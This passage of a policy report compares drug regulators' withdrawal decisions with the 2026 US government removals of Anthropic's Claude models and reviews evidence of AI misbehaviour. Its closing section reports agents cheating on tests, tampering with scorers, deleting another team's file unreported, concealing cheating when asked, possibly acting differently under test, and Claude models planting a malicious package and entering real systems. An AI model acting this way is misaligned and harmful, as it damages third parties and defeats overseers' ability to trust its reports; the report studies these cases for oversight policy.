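| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 98.7% | 5.9 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 98.4% | 30 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 98.2% | 80 |
| Any disease, in a typical conventional trial | – | 2.5% | 90% | 36 |

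The usual 2.5% level is stricter than the best level for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied, and more lenient for the other five. This partly supports the critics, but an agency that feared only the victims of bad drugs would probably be too strict about all 25. Using one level for every disease looks more like the result of flat penalties, though habit explains it at least as well. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, trial designers borrowed these standards from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The FDA can also relax its demands without changing the 2.5%, for example by accepting early signs of benefit.

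### When patients know what they would lose

Tommy's parents never learn about the drug that could have saved him, but people with HIV in the 1980s knew that possible treatments existed, and they organized to demand them. A speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* credits them with making the FDA see that it had been "protecting people to death." Like the weapons scientists who opposed the polygraph, they gave officials a reason to fear being too cautious.

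Patients who have already taken a drug know even better what they would lose. The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the official in the earlier AI example, with equal penalties, is in the position of a drug regulator whose patients don't know what they are missing. People trace harm to her decision 80% of the time if she allows the product and 10% of the time if she removes it. If she cares only about blame, she would remove it once the chance of danger passed about 3%, close to the 2.5% that serves the public. If users notice the loss and the second figure also rises to 80%, she would wait until the chance passed 25%, even though the product is no safer or more useful than before.

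The case of natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, shows what can happen when patients speak up. The drug is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the protective coating of nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of data. Patients who took it had about 68% fewer relapses than those on a placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a presentation by a senior FDA official (Temple, 2014).

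In February 2005 the FDA received reports that two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is usually fatal or severely disabling. Biogen Idec suspended sales and trials that month. According to The Hospitalist, a review of past patients brought the total to two cases among 1,869 people with multiple sclerosis and one among 1,043 with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, or about one in 1,000 overall. Two of the three patients died.

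So few cases were enough because doctors had never associated PML with multiple sclerosis. If an infection almost never occurs in such patients without the drug, even two cases are very strong evidence that the drug is a cause. Two missed warnings would be far weaker evidence against an AI model, because analysts miss warnings for many ordinary reasons.

In March 2006, patients, relatives and others testified for three hours at a two-day hearing on whether to allow sales again. Barbara Crooks, 48, needed two canes or a wheelchair and had given up her job as a medical technician. She had received three doses before sales stopped and considered the drug the most effective she had ever taken for the disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006). Another patient, Pamela Clark, said that "we also understand the risks of doing nothing," BioWorld reported.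 Anita Smith had died at 46 while taking the drug. Her husband and daughter, who were suing both companies, told the panel that her disease was so mild that nobody should have offered her the drug.

The advisory committee voted unanimously to bring Tysabri back and, by 7 to 5, to allow it as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was more cautious, allowing sales to resume on 5 June 2006 but generally only for patients who had not responded to another drug or could not tolerate one. Under the program described in the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could provide the drug, and only to enrolled patients. Each patient was to have a brain scan before starting and regular examinations afterward.

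The FDA acknowledged at the time that there would be more deaths (FDAnews, 2006). By July 2022, Biogen had recorded 895 cases of PML and 215 deaths worldwide (Berger and Hartung, 2023, *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy genetic risk variants for pharmacovigilance of immunosuppressant therapies*).

This counts against the claim that regulators will do almost anything to avoid visible deaths. The officials let the drug return even though they knew doctors would connect further cases to it. They were unusually well protected from blame, because a unanimous committee had advised them and patients who understood the danger had asked for the drug. They also had a sound medical reason. Temple told reporters at the time that Tysabri "unequivocally works," and that people saw no alternative as equally good. No one can tell how much the protection mattered. The case was also exceptional, because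 the FDA had only once before let a withdrawn drug return, according to BioWorld.

The restrictions protected patients and also produced information, and by 2013 doctors could identify who faced the most danger. Among patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML, the risk was below 1 in 1,000 in the first two years of treatment if they had never taken drugs that suppress the immune system. It reached 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years for those who had. According to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024), the rate of cases in the United States rose until 2015 but was stable from 2016 to 2023. That probably reflects better choices about whom to treat. Still, Russell Katz of the FDA's neurology division asked "Does it really help?" at the end of his summary when he reviewed the program in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy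 (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*.

### Makena and the slow removal of an unproven drug

Makena's effectiveness was in more doubt than its safety. The FDA approved the injection on 3 February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, a faster route that lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit if it then runs another trial to confirm that benefit. The early sign came from a trial of 463 women, in which those given the drug were less likely than the others to give birth before 37 weeks.

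The company released the results of the confirmatory trial in 2019, three years late. It covered 1,708 women in nine countries. In Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, the results are as follows:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 5.4% | 5.2% |

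That year an advisory committee voted only 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing two years later, a committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during another trial. The FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions as of 6 April. According to Fortune (2023), the agency had never before forced a company to remove a drug that had received accelerated approval, because earlier manufacturers had agreed to remove theirs before it came to that.

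Some patients told the hearing that Makena had helped them. They were probably sincere, but about 78% of the women on a placebo also reached 37 weeks of pregnancy. Even if the drug did nothing, most women who took it would have had a good result and a reason to believe in it. Analysts who say an AI model helps them could be wrong in the same way if they would have found most of the important reports without it.

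Makena's manufacturer, Covis Pharma, proposed restricting the drug to women at higher risk while it ran another trial. Chari (2022), in *Proposed Path Forward While Makena Remains on the Market*, expected the trial to take four to six years. Covis's evidence that these women benefited came from 87 of the 1,708 women in the failed trial. Covis also argued that withdrawal would leave minority women, who suffer more from premature birth, without a treatment, and might lead patients to use versions mixed by pharmacies under weaker quality controls. The hearing's presiding officer, Witten (2023), rejected these arguments in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* because nobody had shown that the drug worked in any group. Unlike the restrictions on Tysabri, which reduced a known danger while keeping a known benefit, restricting Makena would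 have kept a drug with known side effects and no proven benefit on sale for years.

Several committee members pointed out that the trials had not proved Makena useless. The FDA didn't need such proof, because the law on accelerated approval permits withdrawal when a trial fails to confirm a drug's benefit. By requiring less evidence, the law does much more to help an official withdraw a drug than greater courage would. An agency that authorized an AI model on the same terms could withdraw it after a failed confirmatory test, without first showing that it was dangerous.

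One committee member, Dr. Gass, said leaving the drug on the market would "reflect very poorly on the FDA and our advisory committee." She worried about blame for keeping a product that patients relied on. She could expect such blame because anyone could compare the failed trial's public results with the FDA's decision.

Fear of blame probably explains little of the four-year delay. The drug center had approved Makena itself, yet it proposed withdrawal the year after the results came out. The FDA then took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it, partly because of disputes over documents and procedure. According to Covis, use of the treatment fell by 45% after the trial's publication, while the drug was still approved.

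Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, but the new law exempted withdrawals already under way, including Makena's. The FDA can now ask a company to start its confirmatory trial before accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also shortened the withdrawal process, and the FDA later used the shorter process for Pepaxto, a cancer drug, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal*. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that the changes make a similar delay less likely. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar, was less hopeful, saying that the FDA could still approve drugs on weak evidence out of a wish to help patients and that the faster procedures were still lengthy.

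### Why caution pays less in a security agency

Officials benefit from caution when people can identify the victims of a harmful product. People knew who Anita Smith and her family were, and her disease pointed to the drug. People who die in an attack can also be identified, but someone would have to search the intelligence unit's files to discover that the model had buried a warning. Investigators might do that after a major attack, since the reports and the model's log would still exist, but they would be less likely to do it after an ambush that killed one soldier. Analysts would know immediately that they had lost the model, as patients did when they lost Tysabri.

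Public data on harm also helps. The published Makena trial changed what doctors prescribed long before the FDA acted, and gave outsiders grounds to criticize the agency for waiting. A security agency usually keeps its test results and failures secret, but it could still require users to report every serious error to cleared inspectors, much as Tysabri's program tracked every enrolled patient. These reports would inform the people who can hold an official responsible, but not the journalists and outside scientists whom drug regulators have to worry about.

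The FDA does not use the drugs it judges, so it can withdraw one without making its own work harder. In the Makena case, its drug center sought withdrawal and the commissioner's office would decide. The FDA kept the two apart until shortly before the final decision, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had worked on the matter earlier. In a security agency, by contrast, the authorizing official often comes from the organization that uses the tool. The outside reviewers of the NSA's phone records program and the TSA's behavior detection program could only recommend changes. Some proposals for AI would give the decision to someone other than the user, but most of these agencies currently judge their own tools.

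Lawsuits encourage caution mainly in companies. The Smith family sued Biogen Idec and Elan, but FDA reviewers are immune from liability for negligence, according to the agency's critics. The threat of such lawsuits may help explain why Biogen Idec suspended sales so quickly. But companies can also sue to keep a product on the market, and Aaron said that the FDA has to be careful to avoid such suits. Secrecy weakens only the first kind of lawsuit, because a soldier's family cannot sue over a model they have never heard of, while the developer will notice if a security agency stops using it.

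## What happened when governments tried to remove AI models

In 2026 the US government twice forced AI models out of use. On 27 February, President Donald Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, although the military relied on it for classified work. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. Leaders can evidently give up a model quickly when they want to, which is evidence against any general claim that agencies cannot. But the argument about blame concerns officials who suspect that a model is dangerous, and these leaders gave other reasons for their orders.

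### What the military used Claude for

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes a person familiar with the work as saying that the military used Claude mainly to sift intelligence reports. Claude looked for patterns, summarized findings and gave analysts relevant information faster than a person could. The invented intelligence unit uses its model in much the same way.

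Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News during the war with Iran that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said people still took part in the decisions, but AI was doing analysis that used to take days. He was describing AI in general, so his figures don't show how much of the targeting depended on Claude.

Many users got Claude inside other companies' products. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Contractors also sold the government products that contained Claude or were built with its help. Software companies often buy from one another, and the person using an application may not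 know that it relies on Anthropic, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Officials who want to withdraw a model may therefore first have to find out which products use it.

The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the department's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department and outside cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. By early March 2026, according to CBS News, no other AI company had models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Withdrawing Claude would therefore probably have added a high chance of mission failure (q in the threshold formula), but mainly because no replacement was running.

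### The January memo

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January, which set out seven leading projects for the Department of War, would have deepened this dependence. One project was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, was to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at all classification levels.

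Hegseth ranked slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment under the memo's heading "Speed Wins," next to an instruction to measure how quickly the department adopts AI. He also told leaders to approach tradeoffs between risks as if the country were at war. The memo gives no estimate of either risk and does not discuss what a misaligned model might do.

Several of its rules put the burden of explanation on those who hold back from using AI or sharing data for it. An office that refuses a data request from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Air University reported that Hegseth, in a speech that month, promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress." An official with doubts about a model could reasonably have taken that as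 a warning.

The memo also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract terms did not allow all lawful uses.

### The quarrel over permitted uses

By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

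Talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil had begun the previous fall. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

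The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command by limiting lawful uses of a critical tool, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, commanders had a legitimate worry, because an operation could end before the company responded. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, likewise objected to a "private veto over lawful operations" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use and not operational decisions.

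Anthropic was in effect asking for what this report calls restriction, since the military would have kept Claude for all but two kinds of task. The pure blame-avoider in the earlier example preferred restriction to withdrawal however strong the evidence of danger, but Hegseth chose withdrawal. This restriction came from a supplier, and the formula has no term for the control an official loses by accepting a restriction she didn't design.

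Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called the company's concerns understandable and said he had many other suppliers. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

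### The order to stop

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day. He told every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

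Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, some agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took only interim steps. These were closer to suspension than to withdrawal.

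This contrast helps to separate mission need from blame. Officials at the Treasury and the Pentagon had the same protection from blame, since they could say the president had ordered the removal. If fear of blame had been the only obstacle, the Pentagon could have dropped Claude as quickly as the Treasury did. The Pentagon had six months to remove it because the military was using the model in operations and had no other on its classified systems. The comparison is imperfect, because the Pentagon is far larger and some security agencies also acted at once. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, ordered work using those tools to stop.

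An order from above also changes the incentives of the officials who carry it out. In the earlier example, an official who cares only about blame withdraws the model once the chance of danger reaches 50%. If a presidential order cuts her chance of being blamed for a mission failure after withdrawal from 80% to 10%, her threshold drops to about 6%. In practice she would probably comply without calculating, because disobeying the president carries its own penalty.

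### Exemptions and the use of Claude in wartime

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems. CBS News reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, but Claude was not necessarily running in all of them. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using the products on defense contracts.

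Davies allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances," according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The activity had to be mission-critical, directly support national security operations and have no viable alternative. A unit that wanted to keep Claude had to submit a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

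These terms reversed the usual burden of justification, which in January had fallen on officials who held AI back. In March, it fell on anyone who wanted to keep Claude. A unit's written request would make later harm easier to trace to the people who signed it. If this raised the chance of blame for keeping the model from 40% to 80%, the threshold of the official in the last example would fall from about 6% to about 3%. The requirement that no alternative exist also ruled out requests from units that merely found Claude convenient.

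Davies was more exposed. If she refused a request and a mission then failed, investigators would find the unit's written warning to her that it had no alternative. She would be in the same position as an official who signs the order to withdraw a tool. If she approved the request, her name would be on an exception to a policy that the president had announced in person. No exemption is publicly known, so it is impossible to say whether any unit applied or which danger she took more seriously.

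After the order, sources told CBS News that Claude was still in use during the war with Iran. The order allowed for a phase-out, so this use did not violate it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic nevertheless saw a contradiction, because the department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

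A phase-out can make sense even for a dangerous model. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that losing the model at once adds 50 percentage points to the chance of mission failure, while losing it after a replacement is ready adds only 5. Immediate withdrawal is then in the public interest if the model has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous, and eventual withdrawal is if the chance is above 2.5%. An official who put the chance at 10% would be right to keep the model running while she hurried to replace it, but she should restrict it in the meantime. The Pentagon's publicly known orders set a deadline but don't describe any closer checks on Claude before then.

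### Why removal took seven months

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Davies's first memo allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a second memo that restarted the count and moved it to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense, the two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

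A court ruling is a more likely cause of this delay than commanders' reluctance to lose Claude. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had temporarily blocked the orders against Anthropic but left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The ruling led the administration to remove the label and allow government staff to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). A new memo without the disputed phrase would have let the department continue the removal with less legal risk.

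Passing the order down through the bureaucracy took more time. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Nobody explained the delays. Some officials may have stalled deliberately, but large organizations pass orders down slowly even when everyone agrees with them.

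Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Palantir's Maven, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had written the memo that justified the removal, so he had reason to describe it as a success. But if he was even roughly right, the military was able to replace a tool by the summer that had seemed indispensable in March.

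That matters for the premise that the agency needs the tool. Users estimate q while no substitute is running, so their estimates may be much too high for the following year. Michael himself said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model. An agency that keeps a second model ready has a lower threshold for dropping the first, even if its officials are no braver.

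One anonymous official, less pleased with the tools that remained, told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so it is weak evidence of what the military lost by giving up Claude.

### The model that an agency took up during the ban

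While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies was adopting another Anthropic model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a plan to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos around mid-April. NASA did too, although it had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services in late February.

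In an order of 27 August, Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic in a range of sensitive areas. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael insisted in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company.

This looks like a case of mission need, though the agency's reasons are not on record. Its officials apparently expected enough from Mythos to deploy a product from a company that the president had said the government didn't need or want. Fear of blame should have discouraged them from using it, unless they worried more about an intrusion that Mythos could have prevented.

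The legal basis for this use is unclear. The agency may have had an exemption, or it may have relied on Lin's ruling.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. The laws define the term differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
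|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive, in the majority's reading |
| Early ruling | Blocked the orders, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

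Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. She also found no sign that the department had seriously considered milder measures, though the law required it to. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin could not reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

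The appeals court in Washington took the government's worry more seriously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company's intentions might be noble but did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

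This reasoning would help an official who wanted to withdraw a model on safety grounds. If a court accepts that she need not investigate each use, she can act on a general doubt, which is often all anyone can have about an unverified model. The same reasoning would also protect an official who acted on a pretext. Judge Karen Henderson dissented partly because she thought the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

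On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

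The lawsuits show that withdrawing a model can hurt an official even if no mission fails. A supplier can sue over its removal, and a judge may then read the official's emails and publicly assess her motives. Nobody would have sued Hegseth for keeping Claude. But Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She struck down the label, the boycott and the way the government had imposed them. An official who simply moved her unit to a different model would run much less risk.

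### The June withdrawal

Commerce instead used export control rules to issue a directive that covered only foreign nationals' access to the two models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised AI companies to consider whether they could check their users' nationality, which suggests why Anthropic might have found it simpler to cut off everyone.

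The government cited security concerns (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access began to return the next day. The department dropped the requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

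It is also unclear whether security agencies lost access. The directive covered foreign nationals, so it did not by itself stop American intelligence officers from using the models. But Anthropic disabled them for all customers, which may have included some government users. Lin found, however, that Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude that the military is running on its own systems. If any agency had Mythos 5 on its own systems, its analysts may have kept using it without interruption.

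The speed of the June order fits the comparison with drug regulation. Commerce did not depend on the two models for its own missions, just as the Food and Drug Administration does not depend on the drugs it judges. The disruption fell on Anthropic and its customers. Officials could also reverse the order easily, which lowered the stakes of being wrong. They did so within three weeks, making it a suspension.

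### Whether anyone acted on evidence of misalignment

Michael's memo of 2 March came closest to raising the subject. He warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, that the department would be running a black box with possible hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

The government later changed the last of these claims. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in future updates. By then it was undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot reach it, and the government ended up arguing that the company might poison a later version.

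A model that its developer had secretly poisoned would be doing what the developer intended, so it would not be misaligned in this report's sense. The government's real concern was whether it could trust Anthropic. In Michael's account, the risk grew as the company insisted on its terms, spoke to the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. News reports linked the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the February orders that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

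Two of the appeals judges raised something like the problem of an unverified model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that in May Katsas said Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. Both descriptions apply equally well to ChatGPT and Grok, which replaced Claude, so switching to them would not have solved the problem if unpredictability had been the reason for the removal. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

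The June order is no better as evidence. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but he seems to have meant the word politically. No official publicly cited a test in which either model had pursued aims of its own. Because officials acted without evidence of misalignment, the two removals can't show how much of it they would need.

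Anthropic gave the most specific warning about how a model might fail. Amodei told the department in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the dispute ended with his company excluded from the department's supply chain. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions could discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology. If they are right, officials will receive fewer written warnings about their models, which will make it harder to blame them for keeping a model in use.

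Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, however, reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. A supplier may therefore still object if it expects staying silent to cause it more trouble.

### Who took the blame

Shortly before a war, Hegseth announced on a public platform, in his own name, that he was withdrawing a working tool and that the decision was final. The argument about blame predicts that officials will avoid doing this. If a mission had failed for lack of Claude, everyone would have known that he had removed it.

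He could do this at low risk because traceability matters little without a penalty. The person best placed to punish him was President Trump, who had announced the same policy an hour earlier. Trump had also blamed Anthropic in advance, writing that its selfishness was putting American lives at risk and threatening it with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. After a failure, both men could have blamed the company for leaving them no choice. In the formula, their chance of being identified was close to 100%, but the penalty they could expect was small.

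No publicly known mission failure has been traced to the removal, so this protection is untested. The criticism Hegseth received came from judges, who objected to his motives and methods. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Neither she nor Lin faulted him for leaving the military without a tool it needed.

Responsibility for the original dependence has been much harder to assign. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, but he attributed it to the Pentagon and named no one. Several offices had vetted Anthropic, approved Claude and paid for it, and each could say that it had done its own part properly. This fits premise three of the argument, that responsibility for keeping a tool spreads over many people.

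Politicians gave both orders, and the officials below them complied. An authorizing official acting on a failed test would have had no political order to protect her, and could not have said that the president wanted the model gone. If she had revoked Claude's authorization in late January, she would have removed the only such model from the military's classified systems, weeks after the secretary had told his leaders to accept imperfect alignment. Her commander would have asked for it back the same day.

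## What evidence of a dangerous model looks like to an official

Evidence that AI models had pursued aims of their own was accumulating in the same months of 2026 as the two removal orders, though neither order was based on such evidence. AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and outside testers measured how often AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, cheat. An official at a security agency has to judge how much of this evidence applies to the model her analysts use, and she may also notice how much of it an inquiry could later hold against her.

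| Evidence | Bearing on the agency's own use | How easily an inquiry could blame an official who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside laboratory test | Usually weak, because the tasks and often the version differ | With difficulty, unless someone sent her the result |
| Developer's disclosure | Moderate if the agency runs the same version | Fairly easily, because it has a date and names the model |
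| Incident at another organization | Depends on how similar the use is | Fairly easily after heavy press coverage |
| Near miss inside the agency | Strong | Easily if somebody wrote it up |
| Harm to a mission | Strong on the damage, often weak on its cause | Easily |

Evidence from outside the agency usually arrives first, when withdrawal could still prevent most of the harm, but it is also the evidence an official is least likely to be blamed for ignoring. An official who considers only blame will therefore tend to wait for a near miss or something worse. However, a laboratory test that the agency ordered on its own version of the model may be more informative than a near miss that two analysts mention over lunch, and it leaves a better record.

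### Laboratory tests

In December the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that testers put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

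OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an official can infer little about how often a model cheats from who developed it. Grok is one of the models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon, but it isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon uses version 4.7 or gives it tasks like the ones in these runs.

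The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked. An official therefore can't resolve doubts about a model by questioning it.

Other AISI tests come closer to what an intelligence agency might fear, which is that a trusted assistant secretly sabotages its work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but insufficient, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule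 out that the models behaved differently when they recognized a test.

### What developers have disclosed

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems without permission. Each model was doing a hacking exercise to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

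In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by planting a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

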